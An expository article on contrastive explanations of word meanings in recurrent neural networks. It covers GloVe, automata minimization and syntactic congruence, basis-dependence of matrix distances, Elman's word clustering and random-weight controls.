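# Contrastive explanations of the word meanings learned by recurrent networks

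## Recurrent networks, word embeddings and what a contrast between words can show

A recurrent neural network is a program that processes a sequence one item at a time, updating a vector of numbers that summarises what it has processed so far. Like other neural networks, it learns from examples, with a training algorithm adjusting its internal numbers until most of its answers are right. A recurrent network that has learned to sort texts by topic treats some words as nearly interchangeable and others as very different, and its groupings may not match a dictionary's. Contrastive explanations of word meanings reveal these groupings by comparing words with each other inside the network or against an outside record of how people use them.

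In *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a network on about 20,000 news titles, each labelled with one of seven topics: sport, world, US, business, health, entertainment, and science and technology. The network chose the right label for 81% of some 8,000 test titles, one of which was "exercise helps her age swimmingly". Replacing "exercise" with "sports" in that title makes the grammar slightly worse but changes the ordinary meaning little. The network was trained only to predict topic labels, however, so a dictionary cannot show what it has learned about "exercise" that it has not learned about "sports". The network's weights don't help a reader either, because they are a long list of unlabelled numbers.

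### From a sentence to a class

A recurrent network consists of an update and a readout. The update is

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is a vector standing for the t-th word, hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state (the internal vector that the network carries from one word to the next) just before that word, and hₜ is the hidden state just after it. The process usually starts from a state of all zeros, h₀. The readout is a second function, yₜ = G(hₜ), which turns a hidden state into class probabilities. For the news classifier these are seven numbers that add up to one.

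For the example title, the network looks up the vector for "exercise" and combines it with h₀ to get h₁. It then combines h₁ with the vector for "helps" to get h₂, and so on through "her" and "age" until "swimmingly" produces h₅. The label is the class with the largest of the seven probabilities in G(h₅). An observer can also apply G earlier, to h₁ or h₃, and see how the probabilities change with each word. Wei and colleagues use these stepwise probabilities and otherwise treat the network as a black box.

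F is the same function at every step, so a word's effect depends only on its own vector and the hidden state that precedes it. Once the network has moved past a word, that word can influence the outcome only through the hidden state. Anything the classifier retains of "exercise" when it reaches "swimmingly" must therefore be in h₄.

Two long-established designs for F are the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM). The GRU computes a candidate state cₜ from the new word and the old state, then blends the candidate with the old state, hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ cₜ, where the gate zₜ holds a value between 0 and 1 for each coordinate and ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The LSTM, which the news classifier uses, carries a second vector called the cell alongside the hidden state. Its gates set how much of the cell to keep, how much to overwrite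 and how much to pass on to the hidden state. An LSTM's full memory is therefore both vectors, so comparing only hidden states leaves out part of it.

LSTMs and GRUs were the state of the art for sequences until the transformer appeared in 2017. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token (a word or a piece of one) and uses it directly at each step through a mechanism called attention. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) name training speed as one key reason for the transformer's rapid success, because attention processes the whole text in parallel, while a classical recurrent network must process it one word at a time.

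In 2026 transformers are still the main architecture for language modelling, but recurrence has come back in hybrid models such as Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, which alternate recurrent layers with attention layers. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter transformer design with recurrent layers. The hybrid matched the original on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after 49% fewer training tokens. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) compared the two models' predictions token by token. The hybrid's advantage was larger on content words, such as nouns and main verbs, than on function words, such as prepositions, and it almost vanished where a text repeats a long string from earlier.

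The recurrent layers in these hybrids are mostly linear. Their update has the form hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, so the old state enters only through multiplication by a matrix. This restriction lets training run in parallel. Danieli and colleagues achieved parallel training without this restriction by treating all the steps of a sequence as one system of equations and solving it by repeated approximation. They used this method to train adapted LSTMs and GRUs with 7 billion parameters that predict text about as well as transformers of similar size.

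The main weakness of recurrent networks is still their fixed-size state. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) concludes that attention is needed to recall anything from more than a few hundred tokens back, but news titles are much shorter than that. The difference between purely recurrent and hybrid classifiers matters more for comparing words. In a purely recurrent classifier, a word can affect the output only through the state, but in a hybrid it can also do so through attention, so its effect on the recurrent state is only part of its total effect.

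### Word embeddings and GloVe

The vectors xₜ come from a word embedding, a table that assigns one vector to each word. Its entries can start as random numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the network, or they can come from an existing embedding built from a large body of text. GloVe, short for Global Vectors, is a widely used pre-built embedding.

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, begin by counting. For every pair of words i and j they tally how often j occurs near i, normally within ten words on either side, with a neighbour d words away adding 1/d to the count. Call the total Xᵢⱼ. Dividing it by the sum of all the counts for i gives P(j | i), the probability of finding j in the neighbourhood of i. Raw probabilities of this kind mostly reflect how common a word is. Ratios are more informative, as these figures for "ice" and "steam" from a corpus of 6 billion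 tokens show:

| Neighbouring word | Probability near "ice" | Probability near "steam" | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| solid | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| gas | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.085 | −2.5 |
| water | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.36 | 0.3 |
| fashion | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.96 | −0.04 |

"Water" is common near both "ice" and "steam", and "fashion" is rare near both. For each, the ratio of its probability of appearing near "ice" to its probability of appearing near "steam" is close to one. The ratio is far from one for "solid" and "gas", so these words clearly distinguish "ice" from "steam".

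Pennington and colleagues want vectors whose differences carry these ratios. A ratio is a single number, so they take the difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam" and form its dot product with a vector for the neighbouring word. The exponential function turns differences into ratios, so the dot product should equal the logarithm of the ratio, which is the last column of the table. This holds for every pair if each word's vector satisfies

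wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

Here wᵢ is the vector of word i, w̃ⱼ is a separate vector for word j in its role as neighbour, and the two b terms are single numbers that absorb how frequent each word is overall. Training looks for the vectors that make the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible:

J = Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

The weight f(x) is (x/100)^(3/4) for counts below 100 and 1 for counts of 100 or more. Pairs that never occur together get a weight of zero and drop out, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Rare pairs get less weight than common ones because their counts are noisy. After training, each word has two vectors, and GloVe uses their sum.

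Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors because they have to satisfy similar equations. The Stanford NLP Group, which maintains GloVe, lists the nearest neighbours of "frog" on its project page, including "frogs", "toad", "lizard" and the names of several little-known frog genera. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, retrained the vectors on newer text, partly because the 2014 set has none for "covid". They still see a use for such fixed embeddings in interpretability research, even though transformers have overtaken them elsewhere.

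GloVe is attractive for contrastive explanation because it is built without using news topics. It could therefore serve as a reference embedding, which is made without the task and used to represent ordinary meaning. It does so only roughly, since words can share neighbours without sharing a sense.

### Three things that go by the name of a word's representation

Researchers use "a word's representation" to mean the input vector xₜ, the hidden state hₜ that follows the word, or the change from hₜ₋₁ to hₜ. Two words can be close under one of these definitions and far apart under another.

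A word has the same input vector wherever it occurs, and this vector describes the word before F processes it. F can remove a large difference between two words' input vectors, so that both words have the same effect on the classifier, or it can amplify a small difference.

The hidden state after a word depends on everything the network has processed up to that point. In the example title, the state after "age" also contains information from "exercise", "helps" and "her". If a title begins "cancer patients and the", the state after "the" may look strongly medical even though "the" contributed almost nothing to it. Averaging over many titles reduces this effect but does not remove it for a word that often appears with the same other words.

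The change hₜ − hₜ₋₁ comes closer to what the word itself did. For a GRU, rearranging the blending formula gives

hₜ − hₜ₋₁ = zₜ ⊙ (cₜ − hₜ₋₁)

and this is near zero in two different situations. Either the gate is almost shut, so that the network passes over the word, or the candidate state is almost the same as the old one, so that the word has nothing to add. A strongly medical word late in a strongly medical title could show a tiny change for that second reason. So the change depends on context too, and a fair comparison between two words needs to take account of the states in which each of them arrives.

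### Three senses of "contrast"

In the philosophy of explanation, a contrastive question asks why one thing happened rather than another. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, argues that a good answer cites a cause that made the difference between the two. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than last year. It does not explain why India had a famine when a neighbouring country with the same drought did not, but India's failure to store food might. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, applies the idea to classifiers, using the example of a program that labels a picture as a crow. Beak, feathers and wings are all reasons for the label, but they don't explain why the program labelled the picture a crow instead of a magpie, because magpies have them too.

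Work on language models mostly uses the word in this sense. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Standard methods for scoring the influence of each input word tend to single out "from", which does little more than call for a verb in "-ing". Yin and Neubig instead scored each word by its effect on the gap between two possible outputs. One of their methods was to delete an input word and measure how far the score of "barking" fell relative to that of an alternative. "Dog" mattered most when the alternative was "crying", and "stop" when it was "walking". In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) apply a similar idea to text classifiers, keeping only the features of the internal representation that separate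 one label from another.

For the news title, a question of this kind would be "why health rather than sport?", and the answer would point to particular words in that title. Contrastive explanations of word meanings concern the vocabulary instead, and they use two other comparisons. The first is between two words inside the network, such as whether "exercise" and "sports" lead to similar states or change the state in similar ways. The second is between the network's word similarities and those of a reference embedding, and it is used to find pairs of words on which the two disagree. Wei and colleagues call this second comparison "contrastive". It is more a description than an explanation in Lipton's sense, because a disagreement between two measures of distance does not by itself identify a cause, but an investigator can use it to choose which words to examine more closely.

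Comparing one word with another has a counterpart in the philosophical literature. Miller distinguishes "Why P rather than Q?", where Q did not happen, from "Why P but Q?", where both events happened in different situations. The second form fits the question of why two words move the network in different directions. Lipton gives a medical example of this form. Smith contracts paresis and Jones does not, and the explanation is that only Smith had untreated syphilis. Lipton likens this reasoning to Mill's method of difference, which infers a cause from two cases that are alike in every relevant respect but one.

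By that standard, comparing the average over all titles that contain "exercise" with the average over all titles that contain "sports" is weak, because the two sets of titles differ in many other ways, any of which could explain the gap. Replacing "exercise" with "sports" in the same title, and keeping the other four words unchanged, comes much closer to what Mill had in mind.

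## A word's meaning as its effect on the network's state

Swapping "exercise" for "sports" in one title compares the two words in a single context. The update rule offers a definition that covers every context at once. With the word w fixed, F(h, x_w) depends only on h, so each word corresponds to a function on hidden states:

f_w(h) = F(h, x_w)

The function f_w maps each possible state of the network to the state it moves to after reading the word w. For example, the state after "exercise helps" is f_helps(f_exercise(h₀)). For an LSTM, h is the hidden state and the cell state together. The word's task meaning is this function together with its effects on the output.

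Two words have the same meaning for the network if swapping one for the other never changes the output, whatever comes before or after. Words with the same function always pass this test. Two words can also pass it with different functions if those functions differ only at states that no sequence of words reaches, or if they lead to different states that produce the same outputs whatever words follow. Automata theory handles both cases exactly by deleting the unreachable states and merging the indistinguishable ones.

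### A small automaton

A finite automaton works like a recurrent network whose state can take only finitely many values. The invented automaton below starts in the state "none" and labels a title "health" only if the title ends in the state "enough", which means there is enough evidence for the label. Each column shows the states that one word leads to.

| State before the word | "hospital" | "clinic" | "care" | "the" |
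|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | some | some | some | none |
| some | enough | enough | some | some |
| enough | enough | enough | enough | enough |

"Hospital" and "clinic" have the same column, so they are interchangeable everywhere. "The" never changes the state. "Care" differs from "hospital" only in the state "some", so the title "hospital clinic" gets the label and "hospital care" does not. Replacing "care" with "clinic" in "care hospital" has no effect, because the automaton is still in "none" when it reads the first word.

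Suppose the automaton had two copies of the state "some", both with the same onward transitions, and "hospital" and "care" led to the first copy while "clinic" led to the second. "Hospital" and "clinic" would then have different columns, even though swapping one for the other would never change a title's label. To avoid such false differences, the comparison has to use the minimal automaton, which has the fewest states of any that label every title the same way. The three-state version is minimal. Titles that end in the states "none" and "some" both go without the label, but the two states give different results once "hospital" is added.

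The formal name for interchangeability is syntactic congruence. Pin, in *Finite automata*, calls two strings u and v congruent if, for every opening x and every ending y, the automaton accepts both xuy and xvy or rejects both. He proves that this holds exactly when u and v have the same transition function in the minimal automaton. If the functions are the same, xuy and xvy always lead to the same state, so u and v are congruent. If the functions differ, u and v lead from some state q to two different states. Because the automaton is minimal, some opening x leads from the start to q, and some ending y leads to acceptance from only one of those two states. The automaton then accepts only one of xuy and xvy, so u and v are not congruent. The result covers single words, which are strings of length one, and the argument also works with seven labels in place of acceptance and rejection.

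### The same result with weights

A weighted finite automaton replaces each word's column with a matrix of numbers. It has a row vector α of initial weights, a matrix M_w for each word and a column vector η of final weights, and it assigns to a string the number

α M_{w₁} M_{w₂} … M_{w_k} η

The small automaton fits this format with α = (1, 0, 0) and η = (0, 0, 1)ᵀ. The rows of its matrix for "hospital" are (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1). The matrix for "care" is the same except that its middle row is (0, 1, 0). In general the weights can be any real numbers, and a classifier with seven classes has seven final vectors.

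A weighted automaton, too, is minimal if and only if it meets two conditions, which *Singular Value Automata and Approximate Minimization* (Balle, Panangaden and Precup, 2017) calls reachability and observability. It is reachable if the vectors αM_x, for all openings x, span the whole n-dimensional state space, and observable if the vectors M_yη, for all endings y, also span it.

In a minimal weighted automaton, two words are interchangeable exactly when they have the same matrix. The proof uses an identity from *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata* (Kiefer, 2020). The vectors αM_x, for all strings x, form the rows of an infinite matrix P, and the vectors M_yη, for all strings y, form the columns of an infinite matrix S. Then P M_a S is a table H_a whose entry in row x and column y is the automaton's value for the string xay. If words a and b are interchangeable, H_a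 = H_b, so P(M_a − M_b)S = 0. Because the automaton is minimal, P and S have full rank, so both cancel, leaving M_a = M_b.

For an automaton with n states, a finite set of contexts is enough to test whether two words are interchangeable in every context. Kiefer's algorithm for finding a basis of the reachable vectors returns at most n openings, each at most n − 1 words long, and running the same procedure from the other end returns at most n endings. Pairing every opening with every ending gives at most n² contexts to check. For the small automaton, nine contexts are enough, because the empty string, "hospital" and "hospital hospital" can serve as both the openings and the endings.

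*A Categorical Approach to Syntactic Monoids* (Adámek, Milius and Urbat, 2018) proves a theorem for a broad family of machines that includes the results for ordinary and weighted automata as special cases. In each case, grouping strings by interchangeability gives the same structure as grouping them by how they change the states of the minimal machine.

An LSTM also has a minimal machine in principle, but that machine may not be finite. *Tensor networks, Weighted Automata & Spectral Learning* (Rabusseau, 2021) presents a theorem from the 1970s that a weighted automaton can compute a function on strings only if the table of the function's values, with openings of strings as rows and endings as columns, has finite rank. The gates of an LSTM give no reason to expect finite rank. An automaton extracted from a trained LSTM is therefore normally an approximation, and if two words are equal in the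 automaton, that is only evidence that they are equal in the network.

### Networks with a matrix for every word

Some models have such matrices from the start. In 2010 Rudolph and Giesbrecht proposed compositional matrix-space models, in which every word is a square matrix and a phrase is the product of its words' matrices. Since the order of multiplication matters, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" can have different matrices, whereas adding word vectors would give both phrases the same vector. *On the Correspondence between Compositional Matrix-Space Models of Language and Weighted Automata* (Asaadi and Rudolph, 2016) adds an initial and a final vector to give each phrase a numerical score. The formula for this score is that of a weighted automaton over the real numbers, so the criterion of equal matrices applies directly.

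These models are hard to train because every word needs its own matrix. İrsoy and Cardie (2014), in *Modeling Compositionality with Multiplicative Recurrent Neural Networks*, reduce the number of parameters by building each matrix from a shared stock of base matrices A₁, A₂ and so on, using the coordinates of the word's input vector as weights:

M_w = x_{w,1}A₁ + x_{w,2}A₂ + …

This formula shows when such a network removes a difference between two words' input vectors. The difference between the words' matrices is the same weighted sum of base matrices, with weights computed from the difference between the vectors. If the terms of that sum cancel, the two words have the same matrix.

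İrsoy and Cardie tested the design on rating the sentiment of phrases from 535 news documents. The best matrix-space model, with 3 × 3 matrices, had an average ranking loss of 0.6375, where lower is better. A multiplicative network with a 25-number state, pre-built word vectors and no nonlinearity reached 0.5278, and adding a tanh nonlinearity improved this only to 0.5147. On this task, then, leaving out the nonlinearity so that each word acts on the state through one matrix raised the loss only slightly. The improvement over the matrix-space model is harder to attribute, because the state size and the word vectors changed together. With random vectors and a two-number state, the network without a nonlinearity had a loss of 0.6799, worse than the matrix-space model.

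#### The input switched affine network

Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, designed a recurrent network specifically so that people could analyse it. Its update is

hₜ = W_x hₜ₋₁ + b_x

where the current symbol x selects both the matrix W_x and the offset b_x. There is no nonlinearity in the update. Appending a constant 1 to the state turns the matrix and the offset into one larger matrix, so each symbol's function is again a single matrix. The readout multiplies hₜ by a matrix W_ro, adds a vector b_ro and converts the resulting scores, called logits, into probabilities.

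Because everything before the probabilities is linear, the logits split exactly into one contribution per earlier symbol:

κₛᵗ = W_ro W_{xₜ} W_{xₜ₋₁} … W_{xₛ₊₁} b_{xₛ}

This is the offset that the symbol at position s added, transformed by every later symbol and then by the readout. The logits at step t are b_ro plus the sum of these contributions, with the learned initial state counted as the contribution from position 0. In Foerster and colleagues' example, a network that predicts text one character at a time has just processed "annual reve". The letters "reve" alone favour "r" as the next letter, as in "reverse". Adding the contributions from "annual" changes the prediction to "n", for "revenue".

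However, a word's contribution differs from its task meaning. If a word like "not" only reversed the sentiment already in the state, its offset would be zero. Its contribution would then be zero in every sentence, even though deleting it would reverse the output. All of its meaning would be in W_x, and the formula would attribute its effect to the earlier words whose contributions it reversed.

Giving each character its own matrix made the network's predictions much better. Foerster and colleagues trained the network on Text8, a collection of Wikipedia text reduced to 26 letters and the space, and measured prediction error in bits per character, where lower is better. With up to 1.28 million parameters, it scored 1.58, compared with 1.59 for both an LSTM and a GRU. A fully linear network in which all characters shared one matrix, and so differed only in what they added to the state, scored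 3.1, only slightly better than the 3.3 of a Naive Bayes model.

The design did worse than the LSTM in other tests. With 80,000 parameters it scored 1.92 on Text8, against the LSTM's 1.85. When the symbols were pairs of characters, giving 729 possible inputs, it scored 3.55 bits per pair and the LSTM 3.4. On the larger Billion Word Benchmark, its best result was 1.36 bits per character, against 1.1 for an LSTM of similar size. Applying the design directly to a full vocabulary would be impractical because each word would need its own matrix. With the 216-number state of the main Text8 model, 20,000 words would need over 900 million matrix entries. Multiplying the matrices of a word's characters gives an exact matrix for the whole word without storing one for every word, but only in a network that processes text by character.

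#### Unitary networks

In a unitary recurrent network the update is hₜ = Q_w hₜ₋₁, where every Q_w is a unitary matrix, which is a rotation or reflection if its entries are real. *Assessing the Unitary RNN as an End-to-End Compositional Model of Syntax* (Bernardy and Lappin, 2022) obtains Q_w by arranging the word's vector into a matrix that equals minus its own transpose, then taking the matrix exponential. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so if two openings leave the network in different states, the distance between those states does not change when the same words follow both, however many there are.

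This helps with long-range structure. Bernardy and Lappin trained small networks to predict closing brackets of five types in nested strings. The unitary networks consistently beat LSTMs with the same number of units when compared by their worst error rate across different amounts of intervening material. On a second artificial language, with two interleaved dependencies, neither design generalised perfectly to longer strings, and the LSTMs tended to do better at lengths absent from training.

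Preserving every difference between states also limits what a word can mean. In the small automaton, "hospital" leads from both "some" and "enough" to "enough", merging the two states. A rotation cannot merge states, so a unitary network can at most move the difference between them into directions that the readout ignores.

Even an exact matrix for each word needs an interpretation before a person can understand it. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, distinguish a model's formal structure from its interpretation, which assigns human concepts to the parts and has to come from outside the structure. Comparing words can supply some of this interpretation. A person can learn little about a word from the 46,656 numbers in its matrix alone, but can learn more from knowing that the matrix nearly equals that of a familiar word.

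#### Why stacked layers have no fixed matrix per word

Some newer linear recurrent layers, such as those in the state-space model Mamba, update their state by hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, where Aₜ depends on the input. This update resembles that of the input switched affine network. If the first layer computes Aₜ from the current word's vector alone, each word has one matrix in that layer. Mamba, however, first blends each token with the few before it, so its first-layer matrix depends on a short run of tokens.

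In the second layer, a word's matrix Aₜ depends on its context as well as the word itself. The layer's input is the first layer's output, which depends on all the words so far. "Bank" after "river" therefore reaches the second layer as a different vector from "bank" after "savings", and the layer computes a different Aₜ for each.

The word-as-function definition still holds with several layers if h includes the states of all of them. The combined state after "bank" still depends only on the word and the combined state before it. But the function is no longer linear, because the first layer's state helps determine the matrix that multiplies the second layer's state. In the hybrid that Merrill and colleagues trained, h would also have to include the attention layers' record of earlier tokens, which grows with every word. Swapping words in context is still a valid test there of whether two words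 have the same meaning, but comparing one matrix per word is no longer possible.

### Hard cases

The definition requires two words with the same meaning to have the same effect in every context, including sequences such as "the the hospital the" that would not appear in real titles. Suppose that real titles used "care" and "hospital" only as the first topical word. The small automaton would then always be in the state "none" when it read either word. Both words have the same effect in that state, so their different effects in the state "some" would never matter for a real title. Whether they then mean the same depends on the purpose. The difference can be ignored when describing the classifier's behaviour on news, but it matters when the concern is unusual or manipulated input. Restricting the test to real titles also makes the answer depend on which titles are collected.

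A single function f_w can represent a word with several senses, because its effect can differ from state to state. "Shot" can move a medical state towards health and a sporting state towards sport without needing two entries. Similarly, "care" acts like "hospital" in the state "none" and like "the" in the state "some". If the clue to the sense comes later in the title, f_w can lead to an intermediate state that leaves both readings open. Summarising the function by one average is a problem, however, because the average may describe neither sense.

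Near-equality is a more serious problem, because training adjusts real-valued weights and will almost never give two words exactly the same effect. Any practical comparison therefore needs a distance between functions, with a choice of which states to include and how much each one counts. Nearness also doesn't sort words into clean groups, because "hospital" may be close to "clinic", and "clinic" to "surgery", while "hospital" and "surgery" are further apart than the chosen threshold. A small difference just after the swapped word keeps its size in a unitary network, but in other recurrent networks later words can enlarge it or shrink it to nothing.

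#### Distances depend on the basis

Even in a minimal weighted automaton, where two words have equal matrices exactly when swapping them never changes the output, the size of the difference between two matrices depends on an arbitrary choice of basis. For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace every M_w by Q⁻¹M_wQ and the initial and final vectors α and η by αQ and Q⁻¹η. The automaton still computes the same function, because each Q cancels with the Q⁻¹ next to it in the product for any string. Kiefer proves that two minimal automata for the same function can differ only by such a change of basis.

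A change of basis can drastically alter the distances between matrices. The simplest one rescales the states, multiplying the entry in row i and column j of every matrix by qⱼ/qᵢ. The table gives distances in the small automaton under three scalings. Distance here is the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries.

| Scale of "none", "some", "enough" | "care" to "hospital" | "care" to "the" |
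|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1, 1, 10 | 10.0 | 1.4 |
| 1, 10, 10 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

The nearest neighbour of "care" is "the" under the second scaling and "hospital" under the third, although all three automata agree on the label of every title. Only the distance between "hospital" and "clinic", which is zero, is the same in every basis.

Requiring each row of a matrix to be a list of probabilities rules out these rescalings, but the distances still depend on the choice of states. In the version with two copies of "some", the distance from "care" to "hospital" rises from 1.4 to 2, while the distance from "care" to "the" stays at 1.4. "Hospital" and "clinic" are now 1.4 apart, even though they are still interchangeable. Distances between matrices extracted from a trained network have the same problem, since the boundaries between states depend on the extraction method.

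One remedy would be a standard basis. Balle and colleagues construct one, the singular value automaton, which fixes the transition weights uniquely as long as certain characteristic numbers of the function are all different. It exists only if the squares of the function's values, added up over all possible strings, have a finite sum. Class probabilities fail this condition. For each string, the seven class probabilities add up to one, so their squares add up to at least 1/7. There are infinitely many strings, so the sum of squares over all strings is infinite for at least one class.

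Unitary networks avoid most of the problem. If a change of basis turns one set of unitary matrices into another, so does some rotation or reflection, which preserves all distances between the matrices. LSTMs and GRUs also allow less freedom to change basis than weighted automata do. Foerster and colleagues point out that a nonlinearity acts on particular coordinates, so one can't change the basis and run the same update. That makes the coordinates less arbitrary, but it doesn't make the distance between states a good measure of how differently they affect the output.

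In Foerster and colleagues' network, how similar two characters' offsets looked depended on which directions of the state were compared. They split the 216-dimensional state into the 27 dimensions that the readout uses directly and the 189 that it does not. In the 27 readout dimensions, the offsets of the vowels resembled one another, and so did those of the consonants. In the other 189, the similarities were roughly uniform, and the size of a character's offset varied with how common the character was. In a smaller network that they trained to count nested brackets, 11 of the 35 dimensions had no noticeable effect on the computation, so two symbols could differ widely in those dimensions and still be interchangeable in practice.

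A distance must use outputs to avoid these problems. The tables H_a and H_b from the proof contain only the output values for the strings xay and xby, so changing the basis or splitting states does not alter them. Comparing the tables entry by entry, weighting each context by its frequency, therefore measures how differently the two words behave. For a trained network, this amounts to a substitution test: replace one word with the other in real sentences and record the change in the output.

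## Grouping words by the hidden states that follow them

An older method than the substitution test records the hidden state after every word in a text, averages the states for each distinct word and compares the averages to find which lie close together. It needs only one pass over the text, whereas a substitution test runs the network again for every swap. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, a 2018 survey, traces the method to Jeffrey Elman's early work and describes it as still relevant.

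### Elman's tree of words

For *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) wrote a program that generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs. The program filled in templates, such as a human noun, a verb of eating and a food, which gives "girl eat bread". Elman joined the sentences into an unbroken stream of 27,354 words and trained a network with 150 hidden units (the coordinates of its hidden state) to predict each next word. The input for each word was a list of 31 numbers, all 0 except for a single 1 in a position unique to that word. These vectors were all equally far apart, so the input for "cat" was no more similar to the input for "dog" than to the input for "smash". Any such similarity in the hidden states had to come from word order.

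After six passes through the stream, the network's error in predicting the actual next word was 0.88, compared with 1.0 for an output of all zeros. This is a poor measure because nobody could predict the exact next word of a random sentence. Elman worked out from the corpus how often each word followed each sentence opening, and compared the network's outputs with those frequencies. Against these frequencies, the error was 0.053, and the average cosine was 0.916, where 1 would mean identical proportions.

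He then froze the weights, ran the word stream through the network once more and averaged the hidden states that followed each word, which gave one vector of 150 numbers for each of the 29 words. A clustering program joined the closest vectors, then the closest groups, until they formed a single tree. Its two main branches were verbs and nouns. The verbs divided according to whether they always, sometimes or never took an object. The nouns divided into animates and inanimates, the animates into humans and animals, and the animals into large ones ("lion", "dragon", "monster") and small ones ("mouse", "cat", "dog"). Among the inanimates, "plate" and "glass" formed one group, "bread", "cookie" and "sandwich" another, and "car", "book" and "rock" a third.

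The tree separates breakable things from food, which is odd if it is supposed to show how words affect the network's predictions. In Elman's templates, both kinds of noun occur only at the end of a sentence, and the next sentence is chosen at random. The best prediction is therefore the same after "eat bread" as after "smash plate", and an ideal predictor could use the same state after both. The network kept the states apart, most likely because each still held a trace of the verb. At least this part of the tree seems to reflect the words before a noun more than the noun's own effect.

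### The "zog" test

Elman next tested a word that the network had never processed. He generated 10,000 new sentences and replaced every "man" with "zog", which had a new input vector. After one pass through these sentences with the weights still frozen, "zog" had the same relationship to the other words in the tree as "man" had had. Elman likened this to how a language learner might guess a new word's meaning from word order.

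The test shows that the hidden state carries enough context to place a word among others that occur in similar positions. It can't show that the network had learned anything about "zog" itself. Elman had left two of the 31 inputs unused, and if "zog" was one of them, its connections still had their initial random values. The result also makes the first tree weaker evidence that the network had learned about individual words, since if an unknown word can land among the human nouns from context alone, "man" could have too.

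Context alone is enough to recover word classes, without hidden states. In the early 1990s, Finch and Chater clustered words from large corpora of written English by their local contexts, and the clusters corresponded well to the standard syntactic categories. *Neural Network based Successor Representations of Space and Language* (2022) describes each word in a small vocabulary by the probability that each of the other words follows it. The words formed clear clusters by class with both the true probabilities and those a network had learned.

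### Would an untrained network produce the same tree?

In a footnote, Elman reports Tony Plate's objection that words of the same category will have similar average hidden states even in a network that has learned nothing. This is because they tend to follow the same words, and the hidden state retains traces of those preceding words.

A little algebra shows how this could happen. When the weights are small, an untrained network's update is nearly linear, so that hₜ ≈ Whₜ₋₁ + Vxₜ + c, with random matrices W and V and a constant c. Write m_a for the average state just before the word a. The difference between the average states after a and after b is then approximately

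W(m_a − m_b) + V(x_a − x_b)

With Elman's inputs, the V term is a random difference of roughly the same size for every pair of words. The W term is close to zero for "dragon" and "monster", which follow the same words, and larger for "dragon" and "smash". Words of the same category therefore tend to be closer together, even though W and V are random. How clearly the categories stand out depends on the size of W relative to V.

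Plate's remedy was to cluster the individual occurrences of words without averaging them first. Every occurrence of "boy" should be closer to other occurrences of "boy" than to those of any other word. Elman did this for the whole stream and reports that the tree was the same, except that each word's branch divided into its individual occurrences, with none on the wrong branch. With some exceptions, occurrences of "boy" at the start of a sentence grouped together, as did those at the end. The same was true of "girl".

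This answers the concern that averaging had created the separation between words. But an untrained network might pass the same check, so the separation may not come from training. Testing this requires running the same sentences through a network with random weights as a control and building the tree again.

#### Controls with random weights

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, ran such a comparison with letters. They trained a network of Elman's design to predict the next letter in strings from a small artificial grammar, and clustered its hidden states at several stages. Before any training, each letter already had its own cluster, subdivided by the letters that had preceded it. After 100 passes through the training strings, letters that required similar predictions were grouped together. After 700, the hidden states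 also separated two uses of the same letter. The second "S" in the grammar, which can end a string, was now grouped with the second "V", which also ends one.

*The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (Kolen, 1994) examined an untrained network. Kolen gave the network random weights and a hidden state of two numbers, then ran it on all strings of up to eight letters from a similar grammar. The hidden states still clustered by the grammar's states. In this grammar, the last two letters always determine the state, and a random network tends to group strings by their most recent letters. Kolen concluded that the clusters researchers had attributed to training do not depend on it, and that training mainly adjusts how the network maps them to outputs.

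Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove why this sorting occurs. Suppose that each symbol's function f_s is a contraction, meaning that for some C below 1 and any two states x and y

|f_s(x) − f_s(y)| ≤ C |x − y|

Elman networks satisfy this when their initial weights are small, as they usually are. Each shared symbol then multiplies the distance between two states by at most C. If the N hidden units take values between 0 and 1, two histories that end in the same r symbols lead to states at most Cʳ√N apart. For 150 units and C = 0.2, that limit is 2.4 after one shared word and 0.1 after three. All occurrences of a word can therefore lie close together before the network has learned anything, so passing Plate's check is not evidence of learning.

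How much training helps depends on the task. Tiňo and colleagues used clusters of hidden states to predict the next symbol and measured the average surprise per symbol, where lower is better. On a record of a laser's fluctuations, clusters from untrained networks scored 0.17, and training improved this only to 0.14. On a language of nested strings, which requires longer memory, training improved the score from 0.68 to 0.51, and the best possible score was about 0.48. They recommend always comparing a trained network with an untrained one.

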